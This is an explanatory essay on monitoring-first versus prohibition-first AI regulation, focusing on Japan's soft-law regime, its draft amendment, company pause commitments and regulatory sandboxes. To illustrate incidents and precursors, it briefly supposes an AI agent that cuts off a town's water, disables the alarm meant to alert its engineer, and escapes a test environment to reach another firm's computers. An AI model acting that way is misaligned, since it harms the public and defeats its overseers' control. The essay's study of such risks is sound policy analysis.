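# Monitoring-first and prohibition-first AI regulation when capabilities change fast

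## What monitoring-first and prohibition-first regulation mean

Governments regulating artificial intelligence (AI) can start from either of two defaults. Monitoring-first regulation allows an activity by default, while the state gathers information and adjusts its rules as evidence arrives. Prohibition-first regulation forbids specified practices, capabilities or developments before harm occurs, unless an exception or a licence applies. Both approaches are also used outside AI. In most countries, anyone may sell a new kind of toaster without prior approval, and the authorities recall it if it proves dangerous, whereas a new medicine needs a regulator's approval before anyone may sell it.

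Both approaches are hard to apply to AI because the abilities of AI systems change within months and legislation usually takes years. A ban may describe outdated technology by the time it takes effect. Monitoring protects people only if someone notices a problem in time to act. It is far from obvious that anyone would notice in time to prevent the worst outcomes people fear, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI systems.

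### Timing and binding force

Lawyers call a measure ex ante if it applies before the regulated activity or harm takes place, and ex post if it applies afterwards. Either kind can be hard law, which carries penalties, or soft law, which consists of guidelines, codes and official advice that carry none. A restriction can also come early without a statute. *Lex Reformatica* (2026), a law review essay, notes that rules built into software can block a violation before it happens. Monitoring can be compulsory too, as when companies have a legal duty to report.

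| | Soft: no legal penalty | Hard: legal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring-first** | Japan's AI guidelines | California's compulsory incident reports |
| **Prohibition-first** | A company's promise to pause | The EU's banned practices |

Japan's government asks companies to follow guidelines for managing the risks of their own systems but does not fine those that ignore them. The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices, including social scoring, and backs the bans with large fines. The other two cells are less familiar.

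In September 2025 California enacted the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The act's requirements are binding, but they mostly concern disclosure, and it bans no model or capability. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

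The set of models that count as frontier models changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples from March 2025, and both are now far behind the best systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) therefore defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for training compute.

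The best-known soft prohibition came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which new duties begin. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This was a conditional prohibition, a ban written in advance that takes effect only when a stated trigger is met. It was weaker than many readers thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026.

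Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that it could not always tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it better than a promise that Anthropic would not keep. That seems a fair judgment of the company, but it is less reassuring about soft prohibition, because the company could drop its promise when it wished.

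Still, such promises can change what companies do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists conditions for halting development among the features they share. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of any model that reaches a Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Models had also been involved in a security incident at another company, Hugging Face. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and holding its largest planned run for longer. Some training of Astra continued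 under stricter controls. No law required the pause, and nobody outside the company could have forced a longer one.

The grid's rows concern when a regime restricts an activity. Monitoring can start at any time, so a monitoring-first regime may require tests long before a product reaches the public. It is monitoring-first because it lets the activity go ahead unless the evidence becomes unfavorable.

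### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a classic statement of the difficulty of choosing between the two defaults in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that in a technology's early stages, when it can still be controlled, too little is known about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

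*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and legislators could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are plain, but change is hard because so many other technologies depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, stresses that a successful technology also creates groups with an interest in keeping it.

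Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help. He recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, then undo at little expense. This is partly an argument for monitoring, but Genus and Stirling complain that readers often reduce his advice to a search for errors, when he also wanted societies to keep alternatives open and manage how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. Monitoring helps only while someone can still change course. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies.

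Croy objects that if nobody in 1908 could predict air pollution, nobody could have known to monitor for it either, or what the monitoring would cost. Advice to stay flexible therefore depends on some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. I think this is correct. Deciding which events companies must report involves a forecast, so monitoring relies more on predicting the future than is commonly assumed.

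The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators have coped well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. For example, a new type of engine still emits gases whose effects chemists already know. Regulators have struggled when the mechanism of harm was new, when the harm depended on how people chose to use the product, or when the technology had no clear boundary. The article puts AI in this last group.

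The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law can follow. It differs from the Collingridge dilemma, which would remain even if parliaments could pass laws overnight, because they would still lack knowledge early in a technology's development and face entrenched interests later. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the two together, and in practice each makes the other worse.

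Regulation can sometimes lag behind a technology without disaster. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up later, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts as a rough success, provided the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. With AI, the evidence can also lag, and faster legislation would not fix that. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models raised biological risks, and reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

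### Incidents, near misses and precursors

A monitoring regime must define what it monitors. The standard reference is *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, and a hazard as a potential danger.

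An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If an agent running a water company's pumps cuts off a town's water and hospital patients suffer, that is an incident. If an engineer cancels the agent's shutdown order in time, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Reporting systems differ in whether they collect both. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases from safety-critical industries and includes the degree to which a risk has materialised among its seven design dimensions.

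A precursor is an observable event or test result that makes a later catastrophe more likely, or shows that part of the path to it is open. Suppose the same agent, in a test, finds a way to disable the alarm that would alert the engineer. The test puts no town in danger, but it shows that one barrier is weaker than its designers believed. OpenAI's preliminary evidence about Astra was also a precursor.

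Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control. A model that helped a novice release a deadly pathogen would pose this risk. The cut-off varies between laws and companies. OpenAI counts an outcome as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The usefulness of these signals depends on two intervals. The detection lag is the time between an event and its discovery by someone able to act on it. The response window is the time between a precursor and the harm it may lead to. If the lag is longer than the window, the harm occurs before anyone able to act discovers the precursor.

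### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who does not know whether a technology is dangerous risks forbidding something harmless or permitting something disastrous. A small example shows how much depends on whether the harm is reversible.

Suppose a new technology has a one in ten chance of being harmful and, if harmless, yields benefits worth 10 units a year. The regulator can ban it for five years while researchers find out whether it is harmful, or permit it and monitor it. The ban loses nothing if the technology is harmful but forgoes 50 units if it is harmless, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45 units.

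Now suppose the harm is reversible. The technology does 20 units of damage before officials notice and withdraw it, which stops the damage. The expected harm from permitting it is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, so a trial is much better than a ban. Suppose instead that the technology does 2,000 units of damage all at once, so withdrawing it afterward prevents none of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 units, and the ban is better.

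Permission could still be the better choice if monitoring caught a precursor in time. Let *q* be the chance that officials spot the danger and stop it within the response window. The expected cost of permission is then 200 × (1 − *q*). On these numbers, it falls below 45 only when *q* exceeds 77.5 per cent, so preventing two disasters out of three would not be enough.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the chance of harm is one in a thousand, the expected loss is about 2 units under permission and about 50 under the ban, even though the harm is just as irreversible. Irreversibility weakens the case for learning by trial but doesn't always defeat it. Much of the disagreement about AI is about the probability of harm, which nobody can measure.

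The example also assumes that five years of study would settle the question. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, where wider use reveals a technology's effects, from learning by waiting, where knowledge improves over time without wider use. Learning by doing risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can scale back, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. If some dangers appear only in use, regulators will learn less during a ban than its supporters hope, and may learn nothing.

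### The case for each approach, and for mixing them

The best argument for monitoring-first regulation is that regulators have to define a ban's target in advance, which they do badly when the technology is new and loosely defined. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recalls clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which researchers avoided through incremental advances. The harm from a mistaken ban also tends to go unnoticed, because nobody sees the products that never appeared. Monitoring gives regulators the knowledge they lack. Bommasani and colleagues defend a version of this under the motto "trust but verify", with published safety information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and adverse event reporting. They also observe that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, so monitoring is needed in any case.

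The central argument for prohibition-first regulation is that some losses cannot be reversed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models this with an irreversible action that takes no time to complete and whose rate of occurrence depends only on what the AI agent has the power to do. If that rate is constant at Λ per year, the chance of at least one such event in *T* years is 1 − e^(−Λ*T*). At 2 per cent a year, the chance is about 18 per cent over a decade. The formula has no term for monitoring, so more monitors or more sensitive alarms do not change the 18 per cent. Removing the agent's power to take the action lowers Λ and therefore the risk.

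The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, so a defender of monitoring should dispute those. Many disasters take time, and many give signs beforehand. If officials respond to such a sign by removing the dangerous power, monitoring does lower Λ. The theorem rules out rescue at the last moment but doesn't settle whether warnings come earlier.

Most real regimes mix the two approaches, partly because a ban needs inspectors to find violations and a monitoring body that can never forbid anything can only keep records. Different kinds of AI harm also call for different responses. The World Internet Conference recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and sustained monitoring for those that build up slowly. Where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance, and the means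 to shut a system down.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a rule that combines the two approaches, in which the regulator prohibits a technology from growing beyond a cap at each date and moves the cap as monitoring produces evidence. In their model, the technology is either good or bad, its scale can grow but never shrink, and the firm that controls it may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. They prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed outcome whatever the firm privately knows, and across a broad range of preferences it might have. If the number of possible scales is finite, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow at every later date. The model assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and hold the firm to the limit, which is the hard part for AI.

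## Japan's guidelines and AI law

Japan is the main working example of monitoring-first regulation by soft law. Its ministries have issued guidelines on AI since 2017, and the AI law it passed in 2025 lets the state investigate and advise companies but not punish them. In November 2026 the government outlined an amendment that would add binding duties and penalties for the most capable systems. Supporters of monitoring could count the amendment as a success, since they expect regulators to correct the rules as evidence arrives, but the government could also be admitting that advice was not enough.

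### Agile governance

Agile governance is the Japanese policy doctrine of setting goals, observing results and revising rules in repeated cycles. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry developed it in reports from 2020 onward. The name comes from software engineering, where agile teams release a working version early and improve it in short rounds. The doctrine addresses the pacing problem with rules that state only the goal. These rules last longer than detailed instructions, provided someone checks whether companies are reaching the goal.

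The cycle has four steps, which managers call plan, do, check and act. Suppose a hospital wants an AI program to read scans. The hospital first decides which errors matter and how many it will tolerate, say one missed tumour in a hundred. It then uses the program, compares the readings with later diagnoses, and restricts or retrains the program if it misses too many tumours. The state follows the same cycle when it issues guidelines, monitors companies and the technology, and rewrites the guidelines. Each time through the cycle, someone should also ask whether the goal still makes sense. If the hospital's program begins to order treatments as well as read scans, a low rate of missed tumours is no longer enough to show that it is safe.

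The government applies this cycle to AI policy as a whole. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) lists "agile response" as one of four principles, and officials are to work in the spirit of a "perpetual beta", a product that is always in testing. Under another principle, organisations should try things first, without being bound by precedent or a belief in their own infallibility.

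This advice is sensible for mistakes that people can undo, but not for irreversible harm. The doctrine also depends heavily on the checking step. Companies hold most of the information officials need to check, and under soft law they may decline to share it.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

The central document is the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which the communications ministry and the economy ministry published jointly in April 2024. According to *On the AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.0)*, an economy ministry presentation (Iino, 2024), it combined three older sets of guidance: the communications ministry's guidelines for AI development (2017) and AI use (2019), and the economy ministry's governance guidelines, whose version 1.1 appeared in January 2022. In May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council had asked for "guardrails" to deal with risks while still promoting AI. The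 European Union reached provisional agreement on its AI Act in December 2023, so Japan chose guidelines knowing about the European alternative.

The guidelines address companies that develop AI, provide it in products, or use it in their business. They set out principles such as safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and suggest ways to apply them. A company compares its conduct with the guidelines and decides what to change. It does not have to register, file a report or hire an auditor.

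The ministries have revised the document about once a year. Version 1.1 followed in March 2025, and version 1.2 added guidance on AI agents in March 2026. Rules for programs that only answer questions fit agents badly, because agents also take actions. The Cabinet Office worries about chains of malfunctions that end in large-scale failures, agents that find and exploit security flaws on their own, and uncertainty over who is responsible when an agent does harm.

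In another revision of the guidelines, an expert group has been reworking their list of AI risks since August 2026. *Working Group on AI Risks Moves to a Draft Classification* (2026), from the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞), reports that the group had met three times by 26 October and had moved from a draft list of risks to a draft classification and a statement of its basic approach. The public can read summaries of the discussion, but the secretariat withheld its own papers for all three meetings. This is a weakness in a system that depends on learning, because outsiders can hardly correct an official list of risks if they cannot see the drafts or the reasons behind them.

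Annual revision is quick by the standards of legislation, but it is harder to tell whether it changes what companies do. Companies are not asked to report under the guidelines, so the ministries receive no regular count of the firms that follow them, and outsiders cannot distinguish a company that ignores them from one that follows them carefully. The state can therefore keep publishing and revising the guidelines without learning much about the conduct they are supposed to improve.

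### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Act's main purpose, reflected in its full title, is to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The Cabinet Office gives two reasons for the Act on its web page: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many of its people are anxious about the risks. A government panel heard in October 2026 that only 8.9 per cent of the medical, care and welfare sector and 12.4 per cent of logistics and transport had adopted generative AI, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government's AI Strategy Panel Presents a Draft Picture of 2030* (2026). Such low adoption gives the government reason to fear that strict rules would slow it further.

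The Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of all cabinet ministers and led by the prime minister, and it requires the government to draw up a basic plan for AI. Article 13 provides for national guidelines, which the headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025. These are separate from the *AI Guidelines for Business*, though similar in spirit. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Draft Guidelines under the AI Act* describes them as relying on voluntary action by companies and citizens, backed by technical evaluations of AI models.

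Article 16 gives the state its power to monitor. *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) quotes its main terms. The state gathers information on trends in AI research and use, and analyses cases in which using or developing AI for an improper purpose, or by an inappropriate method, infringed people's rights or interests. Based on what it learns, it may give companies "guidance, advice, information and other necessary measures". Article 7 asks companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government policy, but neither article carries a penalty.

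If a company's AI agent escaped from a test environment, reached another firm's computers and stopped before doing any damage, officials could ask the company about it as part of their research into trends, but the company could decline to answer. The power to analyse cases would fit poorly, because it concerns infringements that have already happened and this was a near miss. Members of the working group that later reviewed the Act raised the same difficulty and asked whether the state could demand a report when there was only a danger of infringement.

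Japan's other laws still apply to AI. A bank that uses AI remains under banking law, and using a chatbot to commit fraud is still illegal. But these laws mostly govern how a product is used. As one member of the working group observed, they leave the development and testing of models without rules, and the warning signs of a catastrophe may well appear at that stage.

### What the monitoring has produced

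The government has used Article 16, and it also responded when people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images. The working group's outline of 18 November 2026 contains the clearest official assessment of how well the article has worked. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Outline for AI Act Review Limits Penalties to Defiance of Reports and Orders* (2026), the group recorded that the state had carried out surveys under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. It named neither the companies nor the surveys. At the first meeting, members had said that collecting information voluntarily worked in some places but not in others, and that some disclosure might now need binding law.

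It is hard to know how much the refusals matter. If two small firms ignored a questionnaire about copyright, that hardly matters for catastrophic risk, but if a leading developer refused to explain how its model had behaved in a dangerous test, the regime failed at its most important task. The working group must have thought the refusals serious enough to mention among its reasons for new legislation, but the record gives no further detail.

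Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is supposed to supply technical knowledge that companies do not volunteer. It evaluates AI models and exchanges methods with its American and British counterparts. The government promises in the Second Basic Plan to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute by recruiting technical staff and building better evaluation facilities, though the plan sets no staffing target. The government also wants the institute to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, and to collect and share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities from other countries.

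In the plan, the government says it will set up ways to feed AISI's evaluation results into the ministries' rules, guidelines and practices. The institute was doing the checking part of the cycle, but the ministries presumably had no settled way to act on what it found.

Japan has also tried voluntary reporting at the international level. The Hiroshima AI Process began in 2023, when Japan held the G7 presidency, and produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the process. Participating companies answer a standard questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and mark AI-made content, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and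 Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT.

These reports make it easier to compare companies, and outsiders can hold a company to the promises it publishes. But the reports mostly describe procedures, such as a company's process for handling incidents, and seldom list the incidents it handled. Organisations also choose whether to take part, so the framework reveals least about developers that prefer not to discuss their risks. It does little to help detect precursors, because organisations answer the questionnaire too infrequently to report urgent test results in time.

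### Two basic plans in seven months

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The government had drafted a replacement by June 2026, and the second plan followed in July. The Japan Herald's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, citing the news agency Jiji Press, links the revision to the growing risk of cyberattacks from advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Few governments revise a national strategy after half a year, and judged on speed alone, the agile doctrine worked as intended.

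The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in its *Opinion on the Draft AI Basic Plan* (2026) that the public consultation had lasted less than a week. It asked for about a month and said it had made the same complaint about the guidelines under the Act. A short consultation saves a few weeks but loses some of the outside knowledge that the cycle exists to collect. This may be reasonable in an emergency, but a government that always consults so briefly will hear mainly from people it already knows.

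In the second plan, the government calls its approach to risk "responsible agile governance". It still aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", but describes the technical, social and national security risks of AI as increasingly complex and serious. The government intends to carry out Article 16 surveys in a more agile way. It will gather information about technological trends, incidents and evaluations at the AI Strategic Headquarters, and use it to prompt ministries to inspect their own rules. It also commits to continuously reviewing "systems and related measures, including the AI Act", which had then been in full operation for less than a year.

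### The draft amendment

The review went to a seven-member working group under the government's AI strategy panel. Professor Shishido of the University of Tokyo chaired the group, which first met on 28 October 2026. Its secretariat presented a first draft of the new powers at the second meeting on 11 November, and the group circulated the outline of its conclusions on 18 November.

The group first separated AI systems above a certain level of capability from all others. It then singled out the risks that someone misuses AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that AI behaves unexpectedly and causes grave disruption. It thought only the combination of high capability and one of these risks needed new hard law, and it left everything else to existing laws and guidelines.

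| | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Working group outline (18 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety measures** | Voluntary, with guidance | Compulsory for providers of high-capability AI |
| **Incident reports** | No duty to report | Duty to report serious harm |
| **State inquiries** | Surveys that companies may decline | Power to demand reports |
| **State intervention** | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then binding orders |
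| **Penalties** | None | For breaching reporting duties or orders |
| **Foreign firms** | No binding duties | Covered if their AI has a certain level of use in Japan |

Under these rules, officials who found a company's safeguards poor would first have to obtain information and recommend a change. If the company refused, they would have to order the change, and they could penalize the company only if it refused again. The working group calls this an "indirect" penalty and considers it more suitable than punishing a company directly for how it develops or uses AI. At the first meeting, some members had also raised the possibility of emergency orders and immediate penalties where public safety was at stake, but the outline's list of powers includes neither.

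The amendment would keep Japan's regime monitoring-first. The group rejected regulating AI development and use as such, and its proposal forbids no model or capability in advance. But monitoring would become compulsory for a small number of companies, which would bring Japan's approach closer to California's.

Under the outline, companies would have to report serious harm that has occurred, which leaves a gap for near misses. The group considers it essential that officials can collect information quickly when serious harm has happened or may happen. But officials can demand a report on a near miss only if they already suspect there was one. A tip from an employee, a journalist or a foreign regulator might raise that suspicion, as might an AISI test. Otherwise, officials would have no reason to use this power, and the detection lag could be as long under the amended law as it is now.

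The companies that spoke to the working group on 11 November disagreed on this point. Google asked that any reporting duty cover only incidents such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan, and that the state impose no duties before a company releases a model. Anthropic called voluntary efforts insufficient. It supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months, and asked that one evaluation and one report satisfy every country. It also wanted reports under the Hiroshima process to count towards the legal duty. A regular risk report could reveal a precursor before any harm occurs, because the company would have to file it whether or not anything had gone wrong. The outline doesn't require regular risk reports, and its approach to reporting is closer to Google's position.

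The outline also does not set the level of capability at which the law would apply, and companies would need to know whether it covers them. The secretariat's papers compared the European and American method, under which a model is presumed to be powerful if its training used more than a given amount of computation. Members objected that the computation needed for a given capability will fall, so the law would also need direct measurements of what models can do. The objection is sound, but relying on such measurements makes the amendment depend on AISI, whose evaluations would have to be good enough to settle a legal question. If a model's weights are published and its developer is unknown, the state would also have nobody to send an order to.

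Foreign companies present a more practical difficulty, because most frontier models used in Japan come from abroad. The group wrote that foreign services should "naturally" fall under the rules once they reach a certain level of use in the country. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, had warned that the burden would otherwise fall on domestic companies that were already taking precautions. Enforcing a law against foreign firms would be harder than including them in it, because whether a company in San Francisco obeyed an order from Tokyo would depend on how much it values its Japanese customers and staff.

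The size of the penalties matters for the same reason, but the evidence on it is thin. The working group's outline gave no figures. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, for companies that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safety measures. The article appeared on a small technology site, so these details need to be checked against the bill. If they are right, the maximum fine is below California's $1 million and far below the 3 per cent of worldwide turnover that the European Union can impose on providers of general-purpose models. Such a fine would be negligible for a large developer. A prison term or the publicity of an order might be a stronger deterrent.

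Jiji Press, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), reported that the strategy panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November 2026, which the government intended to finalise early and then submit to the Diet. According to the report, the bill would require providers of advanced services to take measures against cyberattacks. IT Home's *Japan Plans to Revise Its AI Law* (2026), relaying the news agency Kyodo, adds compulsory reports of serious accidents and penalties for companies that do not comply. At that point the bill had no final text and had not been voted on, and the 2025 Act remained in force unchanged.

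### Did soft law fail, or did iteration work?

The case that the Act failed in its first year begins with the companies that refused to provide information when asked, since the Act relies on them to do so voluntarily. Members of the government's own working group thought that Article 16 worked only in part, and proposed legal compulsion as the remedy. On this reading, companies stopped cooperating when it became inconvenient, as critics of soft law would have predicted.

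Defenders of the doctrine can answer that the government always meant to revisit the question. A supplementary provision of the Act requires the government to examine how the law is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures needed. In early 2025, the government's AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation recommended that the state begin with surveys and advice, then keep examining the system to deal with future risks. Before that, the AI Strategy Team's *On the Approach to AI Regulation* (2024) had included sections on when to apply hard law and on developers of high-risk AI. The amendment is narrow and keeps soft law for nearly all companies, which is probably the kind of change the cycle would produce if it worked.

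The second answer needs to be more specific. If every rule change shows that the cycle works, and every year without change shows that the rules are adequate, then no outcome could count against agile governance. The claim should be that regulators learned something from their own monitoring that they did not know at the start, and that the new rules followed from it.

By this standard the evidence is rather weak. In February 2024, volunteers from a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party were already asking whether frontier models needed binding law. *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024) described the United States, Europe and China as moving towards such regulation. Three of its five authors, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, sit on the 2026 working group. Perhaps two years of soft law confirmed what they suspected. Or the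 experts may have held much the same view throughout, and events abroad may have made it politically possible to act on it.

The working group's reasons partly support this. It cited the refusals under Article 16, the laws in California and the European Union, and growing concern since the start of 2026 about misuse and unexpected behaviour of AI. Only the refusals clearly came from Japan's own monitoring, and anyone who followed the news could have known about the rest. A country may reasonably learn from foreign experience, but its success then depends on somebody else having found the danger in time.

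Soft law seems to have failed at one task, getting information from unwilling companies, but the system's built-in review identified the failure and proposed a fix. The draft bill was outlined almost fifteen months after the Act came fully into force, and it still had to pass. That pace is respectable for most harms from AI, but too slow for a danger that must be addressed within weeks.

The government could largely settle the matter by publishing its record of Article 16 inquiries: how many companies it approached, what it asked, who refused, and how long the others took to answer. Refusals concentrated among frontier developers would support the verdict of failure, even if hundreds of ordinary firms had replied promptly. Internal papers linking the new duties to particular gaps that officials or AISI had found would support the other reading. So would a survey of company practice before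 and after each version of the guidelines, if it showed that companies had changed what they do and not just their written policies.

Later revisions will also give evidence of whether officials are learning from results. If they are, they should sometimes remove a duty that proves useless or raise a threshold that proves too low. If Japan's rules only become stricter, and only after alarming news from abroad, it will be hard to tell agile governance from the usual practice of legislating after a scare.

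## Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited trial in which a firm tests a product under relaxed or specially guided rules. The firm gets help with the law, and the regulator gets to study the product before most customers can buy it. This gives firms a reason to cooperate, whereas Japan's officials struggled to learn from companies that gained nothing by answering questions. Britain's financial services regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced the first sandbox in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

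Although sandboxes are a monitoring tool, the FCA's operates inside a prohibition-first regime. Nobody may offer regulated financial services in Britain without authorisation, and the sandbox gives a start-up a restricted authorisation in exchange for close supervision. Some other sandboxes waive no rules and only give companies tailored advice on how to comply, as Ponce Solé (2026) points out in *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios (sandboxes) existentes en España*. Spain's AI sandbox, the first in the European Union, was mostly of this kind.

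### From application to exit report

A firm first applies to join the sandbox. The FCA looks for a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, a well-developed testing plan, and a need for the regulator's help. Spain accepted applications from December 2024 to 23 January 2025, according to the law firm ECIJA (2024). The government received 44 and chose 12 AI systems from fields such as employment, biometrics and critical infrastructure. All were high-risk, the AI Act's term for systems that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights, such as software that filters job applications.

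Next, the regulator relaxes or explains the rule that is blocking the firm. The FCA assigns each firm a case officer, who helps it obtain the restricted authorisation. In Spain, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, so there was nothing to relax. Participants instead received training and advice on those duties.

The two sides also agree on safeguards. An FCA trial reaches only a limited set of customers, and the firm must be able to compensate them if something goes wrong. The AI Act's rules for real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox give examples of what a regulator can require. According to the European Commission, such a test can last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more. Users must give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the results. An authority has to approve the plan, but the plan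 counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days. Inside a sandbox, a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to third parties.

During the supervised trial that follows, firms in the FCA sandbox test for about six months and report regularly. Spain's participants went through simulated conformity assessments, rehearsals of the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), from Spain's AI supervision agency, lists the topics covered, including data traceability, human oversight, demographic bias and error rates. A simulated assessment can show that a hiring program's paperwork is in order without showing how recruiters will use it, although the agency describes the sandbox as a place to test systems under real conditions.

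At the end of its test, a firm in the FCA's sandbox submits a final report and often applies for permanent authorisation. In Spain's AI sandbox, 11 of the 12 systems had completed the programme by the closing ceremony on 12 June 2026, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). The programme also produced 16 non-binding guides for other companies.

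The last step is to change the rules, and without it a sandbox adds little to agile governance. Spain could not amend an EU law by itself. In May 2026 its government approved a bill that would allow more AI sandboxes but would not change the rules that participants were practising.

Japan changed its rules on electric scooters after trials that began in a regulatory sandbox. The sandbox, open to every industry since 2018, lets companies run trials that existing regulations would otherwise block, provided they limit the time, place and participants. In 2019 companies used it to test electric scooters on university campuses. Trials on public roads followed under another scheme, and since July 2023 people aged 16 or over have not needed a driving licence to ride a scooter that meets the new standards.

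A sandbox can also expose a gap in the law before an accident does. Norway's data protection authority runs one for AI, and an early participant was the welfare agency NAV, which wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The authority concluded that NAV could lawfully use such a tool to support its decisions, but was less sure that NAV could lawfully train one on past claimants' records.

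### Did the British sandbox work?

The best evidence on outcomes comes from finance. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped young firms raise money. Simply comparing participants with other firms would be misleading, because the FCA picks promising applicants, who might have raised more money anyway.

The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so the study could compare the change in firms' funding after entry with the change over the same months among firms that had not yet entered. Based on 56 firms, it estimated that entry raised funding by about 15 per cent, or $700,000 for an average deal. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1 per cent.

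As a second test, Cornelli and colleagues matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms outside the sandbox of similar age, industry and location, and again found a gain of about 15 per cent. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests the case officers' advice was part of the benefit. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that participants were more likely to survive and to patent inventions.

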